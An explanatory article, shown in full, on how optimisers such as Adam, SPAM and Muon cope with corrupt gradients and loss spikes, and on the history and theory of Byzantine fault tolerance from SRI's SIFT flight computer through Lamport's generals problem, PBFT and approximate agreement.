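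Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At 60 million parameters, Adam reached a perplexity of 34.09, Adam with norm clipping 33.33 and SPAM 30.46. At 1 billion, the figures were 16.13, 15.22 and 14.66, so norm clipping achieved more than half of SPAM's improvement over Adam at the larger size. SPAM's resets also discard useful information, and results got worse when resets happened more often than every 500 steps.

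### Sign steps and Muon

Some optimisers limit how far each parameter can move in one step. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) describes Signum as using only the sign of each coordinate of the momentum, so every parameter moves up or down by a fixed amount γ. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) shows that Adam with equal decay rates is a softened version of Signum. This form of Adam moves each parameter by at most γ, and by less when the gradients are noisy.

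A bad gradient stays in the momentum even when the step size is fixed. With a decay rate of 0.9, one gradient a million times the usual size determines the sign of the momentum for about 109 steps, even if every honest gradient has the opposite sign. The parameter moves about 109 times the learning rate in the wrong direction, over three times as far as under Adam, although it then returns to its normal speed immediately. Taking the sign of each gradient before adding it to the momentum would avoid this.

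Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, applies a similar idea to whole matrices of parameters. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure how much. Muon orthogonalises the momentum matrix, which means changing it so that all its singular values are about 1, and then multiplies the result by the learning rate. A corrupt gradient therefore cannot make the step longer.

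In principle, Muon also preserves more of the honest signal than norm clipping does. If the corrupt gradient occupies only one of the matrix's directions, exact orthogonalisation gives the other directions their full weight. In practice, Muon approximates orthogonalisation with about five rounds of matrix multiplication, which with the usual settings enlarge a very small singular value about 480 times. That is far too little when the corrupt part is a million times larger than the rest, so the honest part almost disappears from the step. An attacker can also fill every direction of the matrix, leaving no clean directions to preserve.

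Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) report in *Musec* that Muon is also prone to loss spikes and to weights that grow without limit. They attribute this to the way Muon makes all singular values equal. Their alternative reduces only the singular values above a threshold, and in their experiments it remained stable at learning rates where existing versions of Muon diverged.

### Loss spikes in recent training runs

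Large training runs have sudden loss spikes even without an attack, and these give some idea of how well the safeguards work. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM had more than 20, according to *ZClip* (2025), and each time the engineers returned to a checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches. *ZClip* replaces the fixed clipping threshold with one that follows recent gradient norms, because a threshold that suits the start of a run may be too loose later.

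With clipping on, the largest K2-Horizon model had 154 spikes in the training history that led to the final model and another 222 on branches the engineers discarded. Most were brief, and in the first phase of training, half of the spikes in the retained history lasted four steps or fewer. But on one discarded branch the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and was still above its normal level more than 400 steps later. The engineers went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. The gradient norm was of little use for predicting spikes. It was somewhat higher in the ten steps before a spike, but that rise may already have been part of the spike.

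Restarting can also help distinguish a passing fault from a lasting one. Near step 199,555, the loss of the K2-Horizon model jumped to about 18, and the system restarted it from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked again within a few steps. A random error would be unlikely to recur at nearly the same point, so the cause was probably the saved state of the run combined with the data that followed. A restart from step 196,000 got past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later.

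Adam's loss can spike even without bad data or a faulty machine. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced spikes on the simple quadratic x²/2. As x approaches the minimum, the gradients and v shrink, so the effective learning rate, γ/√v, grows. With β₁ = 0.9, the steps become unstable when this rate exceeds 38. The gradients then start to grow, but v responds so slowly that it keeps falling at first, and the loss shoots up. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes because it makes v respond faster. It also shortens the slow period after a corrupt gradient.

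It remains unclear how many spikes in large runs have this cause. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) points out that the common remedies, such as skipping batches, rewinding and clipping, can help without revealing what went wrong. Faulty chips can cause spikes too, so a spike alone is weak evidence of a corrupted update.

### When the corruption repeats

Bounding each step prevents a single update from causing a catastrophe, but small errors can accumulate if they keep pointing the same way. Qiao and colleagues calculate that if each honest step multiplies the error by r, and displacements of length at most Δ never stop, an error of up to rΔ/(1 − r) remains. With r = 0.99, a displacement of 1 at every step can hold x 99 away from the minimum forever, while the effect of a single displacement of a million nearly disappears after a few thousand steps.

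If the server clips only the average, one persistent Byzantine worker can still move x to any point, at a rate of γc per step. At each step, it sends a vector that points in the desired direction and is large enough to outweigh the others. The same attack works if the server takes the sign of the average or orthogonalises it.

Clipping each update before averaging is much better, but it leaves a permanent error. In the example with five workers and c = 1, the Byzantine worker always contributes −1 to the sum. The four honest gradients outweigh it while they are around 1, but they shrink as x approaches the minimum. When each reaches 0.25, they add up to 1, so the average is zero and training stops short of the minimum. With n workers, one of them Byzantine, training stops where each honest gradient is c/(n − 1), which is small if there are hundreds of workers.

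*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) fixes the length of every step at the learning rate but still replaces the average with a rule that tolerates corrupt inputs. Even with this rule, if the honest workers hold different data, the guarantee includes an error that more training does not remove. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) similarly combines Muon's bounded step with such a rule.

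*Reactive Optimizers* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training of an image classifier. One version used OPAL, a system that revises the optimiser during training, and the others used fixed optimisers. The OPAL version lost 50 and 66 percentage points of test accuracy in the first two stretches, about as much as the others. OPAL tried damping the loss, then clipping, and then added a filter that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean ones. Unlike a limit on the step, the filter acts on the source of the bad gradients. Returning to a checkpoint also leaves that source in place if the same Byzantine worker takes part in the replay.

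## The Byzantine generals problem and its first solutions

In the earlier examples, the median of five updates withstood two bad ones because a single server received all five and computed one answer. If several computers each compute the answer, a faulty one can send different numbers to the others, so that each takes the median of a different list. Engineers at SRI International, a research institute in California, ran into this problem in the 1970s while designing a computer to control aircraft. Their attempts to solve it led to the theory of Byzantine faults.

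### A flight computer that could hardly ever fail

In 1973, NASA asked SRI for an experimental computer that could run the safety-critical functions of an aeroplane, according to *Software implemented fault tolerance*, SRI's short history of the project. The computer was called SIFT, short for "Software Implemented Fault Tolerance", because it handled faults mostly with programs rather than special hardware. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) explains that NASA wanted it because it was studying fuel-saving aircraft with much smaller stability margins, which would be safe only as long as a computer kept correcting their flight. On the airliners of the time, the crew could take over a failed computer's work or do without it.

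*Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Goldberg, Green and colleagues, 1984) gives the target as a chance of failure below one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A conventional computer fell far short because it needed several hundred chips, and even a good chip had about a one in ten million chance of failing permanently in any given hour. With 300 such chips, one would fail about every 33,000 hours, whereas the target allowed one failure in ten billion hours.

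SIFT therefore ran each critical task on several ordinary computers, usually three. Each computer wrote its result into its own memory, and any computer that needed the result read all three copies and took a two-out-of-three vote. Software recorded the disagreements, identified the faulty computer and gave its tasks to others.

Such a vote masks one wrong result if the two good computers produce identical results, which requires identical inputs. But the computers also had to synchronise their clocks, settle on a value for each sensor reading and agree on the results of diagnostic tests, and for these tasks they had no common input. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, admit that SIFT's designers had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would work here too. In a note on the paper, Lamport recalls that people generally believed three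 processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

SIFT could tolerate differences of up to about 50 microseconds between its computers' clocks. No two clocks run at exactly the same rate, so the computers had to correct them regularly. In the traditional method, each of three clocks reads the other two and sets itself to the median. This can fail if a faulty clock shows different times to the other two. Suppose clock A is fast and shows 100, clock B shows 98, and clock C is faulty, showing 102 to A and 96 to B. A takes the median of 98, 100 and 102, which is 100, and B takes the median of 96, 98 and 100, which is 98, so neither clock changes. If this happens at every correction, A and B drift apart until the system fails, even though both have applied the median correctly.

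A clock can equivocate like this by accident. The clocks read each other by timing an electrical pulse, and two detectors may register a badly degraded pulse at different moments. Nobody can measure a failure rate of one in billions of hours by testing, so Wensley and colleagues had to prove that SIFT was reliable enough. The proof had to cover even a fault that seemed "unrealistically malicious", unless they could show that it was sufficiently improbable. They did not know how likely this clock fault was, so they could not leave it out.

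### What the processors have to agree on

A and B could try to expose C by comparing their readings. A read 102 from C, and B would report that C had shown it 96. But A would get the same report if C had shown 102 to both and B was faulty, so A can't tell whether B or C is to blame. B has the same problem with A's report.

Pease and colleagues defined the goal precisely and called it interactive consistency. Each processor starts with a private value, such as its clock time, and exchanges messages with the others. All good processors must end up with the same list, which has one value for every processor. The entry for each good processor must be its true private value, but the entry for a faulty processor can be anything. The processors don't need to find out which of them are faulty. Each good processor can then apply the same function to its list, such as the median, and get the same answer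 as the other good processors.

Two years later, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story. Divisions of an army surround an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, but some of them are traitors. They could each announce an opinion and follow the majority, but this works only if all the loyal generals count the same votes. It is therefore enough to solve the problem for one vote at a time. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants, and the method must satisfy two conditions:

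- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. If the lieutenants always retreat, they satisfy IC1, and if they always do what the commander tells them, they satisfy IC2. Satisfying both is hard without knowing who is loyal. To share their opinions, the generals take turns as commander, each sending their own opinion as the order.

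In a note on the 1982 paper, Lamport recalls noticing that Edsger Dijkstra's problem about philosophers around a dining table had attracted more attention than he thought it deserved. He concluded that the best way to publicise a problem was to present it as a story. He borrowed the generals from an older puzzle about messengers who may never arrive, and made them Albanian because Albania was then so closed that he expected no Albanians to object. Jack Goldberg, a colleague at SRI, pointed out that there were Albanians elsewhere and that the country might not stay closed, so Lamport chose "Byzantine" instead. He says the main reason for the paper was to give the problem this name.

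### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Lamport and colleagues first consider "oral" messages, whose content is entirely up to the sender, like that of ordinary computer messages. A general who passes on an order can therefore misreport it. With a commander and two lieutenants, Lieutenant 1 may face either of these situations:

| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
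|---|---|---|
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack |
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | attack | retreat |
| Lieutenant 2's report to Lieutenant 1 | "he said retreat" | "he said retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases. In the left-hand case the commander is loyal, so by IC2 Lieutenant 1 must attack. Because he can't tell the cases apart, he must also attack in the right-hand case. But there Lieutenant 2 is loyal and has an order to retreat. He must obey it, because as far as he can tell, the commander could be loyal and Lieutenant 1 could be lying. One loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which violates IC1.

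Exchanging more messages does not help the generals. The 1980 paper proves the result for any number of rounds by specifying, for every possible chain of reports, a reply from the traitor that keeps the situations indistinguishable. Lamport and colleagues refer readers to that proof and warn them to be suspicious of the informal version in their own paper, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results about such algorithms.

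Larger groups have the same problem if a third of their members are traitors. Suppose six generals had a method that coped with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, which the method is supposed to tolerate, so three generals could cope with one traitor after all. Since they can't, the method for six cannot exist. The same argument rules out any method for 3m generals and m traitors, so the generals need at least 3m + 1. (The paper calls the imagined larger group "Albanian generals", so the original nationality survives in the proof.)

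Three generals with one traitor among them can't reach even approximate agreement. Suppose the commander sends a time of attack. Loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of each other and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the ordered time. If the generals could do this, they could also solve the original problem. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time is 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one whose time is 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between copies the other's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants have times at most ten minutes apart, so one cannot decide to attack while the other decides to retreat. But the original problem has no solution for three generals with one traitor, so approximate agreement must be impossible too. The result matters for SIFT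 because its clocks only needed to be close to each other.

### Four generals and one traitor

With a fourth general, two rounds of messages are enough. In the first round, the commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. In the second, each lieutenant reports the order he received to the other two. Every lieutenant then has three versions of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and obeys the majority. If a message does not arrive, the recipient counts it as "retreat".

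Suppose Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders an attack:

1. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3.
2. Lieutenant 1 reports "attack" to Lieutenants 2 and 3.
3. Lieutenant 2 reports "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3.
4. Lieutenant 3 reports "retreat" to Lieutenants 1 and 2.

Lieutenant 1 has "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 also has two "attack" messages and one "retreat", so he attacks too. Lieutenant 3 could have told them different things without changing the result, because each of them already has two correct copies of the order.

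Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. All three lieutenants are loyal and report what they received:

| | From the commander | From the other lieutenants | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | attack |
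| Lieutenant 3 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | attack |

Lieutenant 2 disobeys the order he received, which IC2 allows because the commander is disloyal. All three lieutenants have the same set of versions, so they reach the same decision whatever the commander sends. If there were more than two possible orders and all three versions differed, the lieutenants would all use the same default.

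The loyal generals may never learn who the traitor was. In the first example, Lieutenant 1 received two messages saying "attack" and one from Lieutenant 3 saying "retreat". He would have received the same messages if a disloyal commander had sent "retreat" to Lieutenant 3 alone. This kind of doubt made agreement impossible with three generals, but with four, attacking is the right decision whether the traitor is Lieutenant 3 or the commander.

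SIFT used the same exchange for its clocks. Suppose a fourth clock, D, is good and shows 99, while the faulty clock C shows 102 to A, 96 to B and 101 to D. After A, B and D exchange these readings, each has three different values for C and no majority, so each enters a blank for C. Their lists then contain only 100, 98 and 99, and all three set themselves to the median, 99. If C had shown the same value to two of them, that value would have had a majority and appeared on all three lists. The clocks would then have discarded it if it was too far from the others.

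### More traitors, more rounds

Two rounds are not enough for two traitors. A disloyal commander can send conflicting orders, and a disloyal lieutenant can then report different things to different colleagues, so the loyal lieutenants no longer end up with the same versions of the order. The solution is to protect the reports in the same way as the order. Each lieutenant passes on what he received by acting as the commander in a smaller run of the procedure, which leaves out the original commander and has one fewer traitor to tolerate. With m traitors, the reports go m levels deep, and the generals exchange messages for m + 1 rounds.

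This works for any group of at least 3m + 1 generals, which has at least 3m lieutenants. If the commander is loyal, at most m lieutenants are traitors, so most of the versions that a loyal lieutenant receives are correct. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 lieutenants are traitors, which is fewer than a third, so the smaller procedure works for each report and all loyal lieutenants end up with the same versions.

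The number of messages grows very fast. With n generals, the last round alone takes (n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − m − 1) messages:

| Traitors | Generals needed | Rounds | Messages in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 120 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,024 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 95,040 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 3,603,600 |

These figures are for one order from one commander. If every general needs to share a value, they have to run the procedure once per general. They can bundle many of the messages together, but the amount of information still grows very quickly.

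Dolev, Fischer and colleagues (1982), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication*, avoided this explosion. Each process mostly sends the names of others that it believes have endorsed the original message, rather than whole chains of reports, and counts the support for each name. With at most t faulty processes, any t + 1 supporters include at least one correct process, so a process that receives a claim from t + 1 others can safely repeat it. Any 2t + 1 supporters include at least t + 1 correct ones, which is enough to convince the remaining correct processes, so the process then treats the claim as confirmed. Further rules stop faulty processes from adding support so late that only some of the others receive it.

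The algorithm needs 2t + 3 rounds to tolerate t faults, so five faults require 13 rounds instead of six, but the total length of the messages grows only polynomially with the number of processes. Fischer and Lynch had shown that no algorithm can guarantee agreement in fewer than t + 1 rounds.

Dolev and colleagues also point out that if more than t processes are faulty, the correct ones may fail to agree and never notice.

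The oral-message procedure also requires that every message arrive unaltered, that the recipient know who sent it, and that the recipient be able to tell when a message is missing. In practice, detecting a missing message requires a known limit on delays and roughly synchronised clocks. Agreement without such timing guarantees is a different problem. With only 3m + 1 generals, every pair also needs a direct link. Lamport and colleagues count a broken link as one of the m faults, since its effects look the same as those of a faulty processor.

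### Signed messages

The three-general problem has no solution because a lieutenant can lie about what the commander said. Signatures prevent this. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. Traitors can still forge each other's signatures.

Under these conditions, three generals can cope with one traitor. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he can't forge the loyal commander's signature on an order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 has only the order to attack and obeys it. If the commander is the traitor and signs conflicting orders, the lieutenants show each other what they received. Both then have the same two orders and know the commander is the traitor, because only he could have signed both. They apply a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating if the orders conflict.

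With more traitors, each lieutenant adds his own signature to every new order he receives and passes it on. He can stop once an order carries the signatures of m lieutenants as well as the commander's. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 lieutenants are, so at least one of those m signatures belongs to a loyal lieutenant, who has made sure everyone gets the order. All loyal lieutenants therefore collect the same set of orders. This again takes m + 1 rounds, but it works with any number of traitors. If eight of ten generals are traitors, the other two still satisfy both conditions. The network can also be sparser, as long as messages can travel between any two loyal generals through other loyal ones.

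If the only danger is random faults, a signature can be very simple. In a scheme from the 1982 paper, messages are numbers below some power of two, P, and each processor has a secret odd number, K. It signs a message by multiplying it by K and keeping the remainder after division by P. With P = 16 and K = 3, the signature of 5 is 15. To check it, another processor multiplies 15 by 11, the inverse of 3, and divides the result, 165, by 16. The remainder is 5, the original message. With a large P, a processor that malfunctions at random is very unlikely to produce a valid signature for someone else's message. An attacker could easily work out K from the inverse, so protection against sabotage requires real cryptography.

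Lamport thinks most people missed this distinction. In his note on the 1980 paper, he complains that designers reject signatures because cryptographic ones take a lot of computation, and then build systems with more processors than they need.

### Agreement and a correct answer

In the same note, Lamport writes that 2m + 1 processors are enough to tolerate m faults if they use signatures, whereas in the 1980 and 1982 papers signed messages work with any number of faults. He does not explain the difference there, but it most likely comes from what the processors have to achieve. IC1 and IC2 only require them to agree on what each one sent. A flight computer also has to act correctly on the agreed values, which requires a majority of non-faulty processors.

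Suppose four processors use signatures, and two of them are faulty. The aircraft is at 9,000 metres, but the faulty processors report zero. The two good processors get identical lists, 0, 0, 9,000 and 9,000, which satisfy both conditions but give them no way to choose the right altitude. With a fifth, good processor, the list has three correct values, so the median is right.

Lamport and colleagues describe majority voting as the only way they know to make a reliable computer, apart from using intrinsically reliable components. Outvoting m wrong results requires at least m + 1 right ones, or 2m + 1 processors in all. Without signatures, the minimum of 3m + 1 processors already includes this majority, so the two requirements are easy to confuse.

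Agreement also doesn't correct bad input. If a broken sensor sends the same meaningless number to every processor, the processors will all agree on it. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several sensors for any important input, but the processors must still agree on what each sensor reported before they can compare the readings.

### Byzantine faults in aircraft and spacecraft

SRI and its contractor built SIFT and delivered it to NASA's Langley Research Center, where, according to SRI, it ran for years. Goldberg and colleagues report that debugging took so much effort that they never ran the planned tests with injected faults. They add that many designers of fault-tolerant computers apparently still did not know that three clocks are not enough. RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, suggests that practitioners were slow to take the problem seriously partly because the solutions needed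 so many processors and so much computing time.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) aims to correct misconceptions about the problem with examples of real faults. According to RVS, a series of incidents in the digital control system of a major airliner type almost led to all aircraft of that type being grounded.

NASA's *Test Stories* describes a disagreement among the space shuttle's four main computers on 13 May 2008, during fuelling for the mission STS-124. One computer disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second one disagreed with all the others, and the countdown had to stop. While engineers were looking for the cause, the remaining two computers also split, so no two of the four agreed. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to the computers, none of which was faulty. The diode shortened some of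 the electrical pulses on the shared data line, and each computer stopped recognising them at a different point, depending on the sensitivity of its receiver. As the crack widened, more of the receivers missed bits.

The diode had the same effect as the disloyal commander, although it sent the same signal down one wire to everyone. Lamport and colleagues had warned in 1982 that a shared wire would not solve the problem, because some processors may read a marginal signal as 0 and others as 1. Four computers were enough to tolerate the fault, according to NASA, but the software for handling disagreements did not deal with Byzantine faults correctly. In an earlier laboratory incident, a technician had put the wrong resistors on the end of a data line, and the resulting signal reflections split the four computers into two disagreeing pairs.

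Timing errors can have the same effect. NASA also describes experiments that exposed a chip for a vehicle data network, TTP/C, to radiation. Some of the damaged chips sent their messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted a message that came a little early, while chips with slow clocks rejected it. The network had a service meant to keep all the chips in agreement about which ones were working properly, and it responded by cutting off communication between the two groups. In some runs, the faulty chip kept transmitting and dividing the others until the whole system failed.

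*What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) describes a more recent case. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed in Taipei. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers did not work, and the aircraft stopped about ten metres from the end of the runway. Each computer has two channels that check each other. Taiwan's investigators found that the channels were not synchronised closely enough, so they read changing inputs at different moments, got different values and disagreed. The investigators regarded this as an unusual edge case, but Daniels sees it as an instance of the Byzantine generals problem and believes Lamport's solution would have prevented the failure. The 1982 paper had already noted that even a working input unit can give processors different values if they read it while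 its value is changing.

Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, agrees with Daniels's diagnosis and adds that a colleague had found an earlier case on an A330 that investigators had not recognised as Byzantine. He expected the recommended fixes to make a repeat less likely but not to remove the underlying problem.

Engineers also disagree about signatures. *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004) concludes that cryptography is not a useful solution in actual systems. It argues that most solutions need a "Byzantine filter", a circuit that turns an ambiguous signal into an unambiguous one. With or without signatures, relaying works only if a good processor passes on a clean copy of what it received, but a marginal voltage can sometimes pass through a circuit and remain marginal.

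The Boeing 777 has both kinds of protection, according to Driscoll, who worked on its cockpit information system. That system fully covers Byzantine faults. The flight control system uses a method similar to signed messages, and the method's coverage is harder to prove. The flight control system's designers discovered the problem late, when the data network no longer had enough spare capacity for a full exchange of messages.

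## Replication and approximate agreement, and what changes when the messages are gradients

The generals' algorithms reach agreement on one value at a time, and they assume that every message arrives within a known time limit. Later research covered networks with unpredictable delays, services that process long sequences of requests, and numbers that only have to be roughly equal. Training raises all three problems, because machines can be slow, the same procedure is repeated hundreds of thousands of times, and the messages consist of real numbers.

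### Slow computers and dead ones

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that uncertainty about timing can prevent agreement even if no computer sends false information. In the paper's model, several computers must agree on a single bit. Every message arrives intact and exactly once, but it may take any length of time. The computers have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use time-outs, and one of them may stop without warning. Under these conditions, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the computers will ever decide.

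The theorem holds even for a very weak kind of agreement. Only one computer has to eventually decide, and any others that decide must choose the same bit. Both bits must be possible outcomes, which rules out a procedure that always outputs 0.

In the proof, a system is open if it could still end with either bit, depending on the order in which messages arrive. Some starting point must be open. Suppose that with three computers, the inputs 000 lead to the answer 0 and the inputs 111 lead to 1. The sequence 000, 001, 011, 111 changes one input at a time, so if none of these starting points were open, the answer would have to switch from 0 to 1 between two neighbours, such as 001 and 011, which differ only in the second computer's input. But that computer may have crashed before sending any messages. The others can't tell the two cases apart, so they must give the same answer in both.

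From an open state, unlucky delays can keep the system open forever. Fischer and colleagues show that whenever a message is on its way to a computer P, other messages can arrive first in an order that leaves the system open after P receives it. If this were impossible, some event would have to flip the final answer by happening just before the message reaches P. An event at another computer can't do this, because the two events don't affect each other and their order makes no difference. An event at P can't do it either, because P might stop before telling anyone, and the others would have to decide without knowing whether the event had happened. So even if every message arrives and no computer fails, the computers may never decide.

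Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of reaching agreement in practice. They called for more realistic assumptions about timing, or for weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They noted that the database protocols of the time seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow computer can hold up all the others. Their theorem implies that every such protocol that cannot rely on timing has one. One slow computer can also hold up an all-reduce at every step.

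The theorem does not apply to training with a reliable server, because the proof assumes that any computer can stop. A server that never fails can choose a value and announce it to the other computers.

Most networks deliver most messages reasonably fast. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied two cases that fall between having a known limit on message delays that always holds and having no limit at all. In the first, a limit exists but nobody knows it. In the second, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown time. Engineers can't simply guess a limit and treat every late computer as faulty, because if the guess is too short, all the computers may soon count as faulty, and a guarantee about the correct ones would then apply to none of them.

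Their solution separates safety from termination. Correct computers must never disagree, however late the messages are, but they only have to reach a decision once messages start arriving on time. The good period need not last forever, only long enough to finish. The numbers of computers required to tolerate f faults are:

| Type of fault | Known limit on delays | Partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|
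| Crashes | any number of faults | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number of faults | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

When message delays are uncertain, signatures no longer reduce the number of computers needed. Suppose A and B are honest, C is Byzantine, and messages between A and B are slow. A can't wait for B, which might have crashed, so it has to decide based on what C sends, and B must do the same. C signs a 0 for A and a 1 for B. The two signatures together would expose C, but A and B compare them only after they have decided differently.

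The 2007 Dijkstra Prize citation (DISC, 2007) credits this work with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems. The best-known such system appeared in 1999.

### Replicating a service

In state machine replication, several computers called replicas run copies of the same program, which processes a long series of requests, as a file server or a bank's database does. The replicas start in the same state, and the program is deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always has the same result. If the replicas also process the same requests in the same order, their states stay identical, and a client can compare their replies. The replicas therefore need to agree on the order of the requests.

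Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented a protocol for doing this with 3f + 1 replicas, up to f of which may be Byzantine. One replica, the primary, proposes the order, and the others are backups. A request goes through these stages:

1. **Request:** The client sends its request to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare:** The primary gives the request a sequence number and announces it to the backups.
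3. **Prepare:** Each backup that accepts the number tells all the other replicas. A replica is "prepared" when it has the primary's proposal and 2f matching messages from backups.
4. **Commit:** Each prepared replica announces this to the others. A prepared replica with 2f + 1 matching commit messages, including its own, executes the request as soon as it has executed all earlier ones.
5. **Reply:** The client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be honest.

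The system needs 3f + 1 replicas because it can't distinguish a slow replica from a faulty one. Since f of the n replicas may never answer, the others must proceed after hearing from n − f. But the silent replicas may be honest and slow, and f of those that answered may be Byzantine. The remaining n − 2f honest answers must outnumber the f Byzantine ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

With four replicas, every decision needs the support of three. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of which is honest. Suppose a Byzantine primary tells one backup that request number 7 is a deposit and tells another that it is a withdrawal. The two requests can't both get three supporters, because at least one honest replica would have to support both.

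The commit stage is needed because the replicas may have to replace the primary. A prepared replica has proof that no other request can get the same number from the current primary, but the other replicas may not have that proof yet. If the replica executed the request immediately, a new primary might give the number to a different request. After the commit stage, at least f + 1 honest replicas are prepared. Any 2f + 1 replicas that take part in changing the primary must include one of them, so the request keeps its number.

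Castro and Liskov use time-outs only to decide when to replace a primary. A time-out that is too short slows the service but doesn't leave its replicas in different states. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, however, relied on timing for correctness. An attacker could get honest replicas excluded as faulty by delaying messages to them, which is usually easier than taking over a replica. Castro and Liskov's replicated file service was only 3% slower than the standard unreplicated version.

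The protocol assumes that replicas fail independently. To make this hold against an attacker, Castro and Liskov recommend giving replicas different versions of the program and the operating system, different passwords and different administrators. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about their paper, points out that even separately written programs may share errors, since programmers tend to make similar mistakes in similar places. The workers in a training run normally use identical software on identical chips. A bug in that software can affect all n workers at once, which is more faults than any choice of f allows for.

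Replication also can't help against a client that sends bad data. Castro and Liskov give the example of a faulty client that writes garbage to a shared file. Every honest replica then stores the same garbage, and the protocol can only check whether the client has permission to write. Workers that train with a server are its clients. A replicated server that averages updates would order a Byzantine worker's update correctly and apply it without error, and the update would still ruin the model.

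### Approximate agreement on one number

Averaging real numbers seems closer to the approximate agreement problem, in which the computers' final values need only be close to each other. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) describes this problem. Each computer starts with a real number, such as a clock time or a sensor reading. All honest computers must finish within some chosen distance ε of each other, and each final value must lie within the range of the honest starting values.

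In each round, every computer sends its current value to all the others and collects n values, including its own. It discards the f highest and f lowest. It then sorts the remaining values from low to high, selects the smallest and every f-th one after that, and takes the average of the selected values as its new value.

With four computers and f = 1, this means dropping the highest and lowest values and averaging the middle two. Suppose A, B and C are honest and start at 0, 4 and 8, while D is Byzantine and sends each of them a different number:

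| Computer | Value from D | All four values, sorted | Middle two | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −100, 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 0, 4, 8, 100 | 4, 8 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 0, 4, 5, 8 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |

The spread of the honest values has fallen from 8 to 4. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues prove that it at least halves in every round if n is at least 3f + 1, so after ten rounds it is below 0.01. D can't move anyone's value outside the honest range, for the same reason that a minority of bad values can't move a median outside it.

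The method also works when message delays have no limit. This does not contradict the theorem of Fischer and colleagues, which concerns exact agreement. In this version, each computer continues after receiving n − f values. Two honest computers may have received values from different senders, as well as different false values, so their lists can differ more than when delays are limited. This version needs more than 5f computers, although later algorithms need only 3f + 1.

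Approximate agreement uses repeated rounds because the computers receive different lists and must bring their values closer together. In training, a single server has only one list, so it would need only one round of trimming the extreme updates and averaging the rest.

### Approximate agreement on vectors

An update has d entries, and agreeing on each entry separately can produce a vector that is not a weighted average of the honest vectors. For example, if the honest vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each entry is 0, so the combined vector is (0, 0, 0). But the entries of any weighted average of these three vectors add up to 1, and the entries of the combined vector add up to 0.

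Mendes and Herlihy (2013), in *Multidimensional approximate agreement in Byzantine asynchronous systems*, studied approximate agreement on vectors. The final vectors must usually lie in the convex hull of the honest starting vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points this is the line segment between them, and for three it is normally a triangle.

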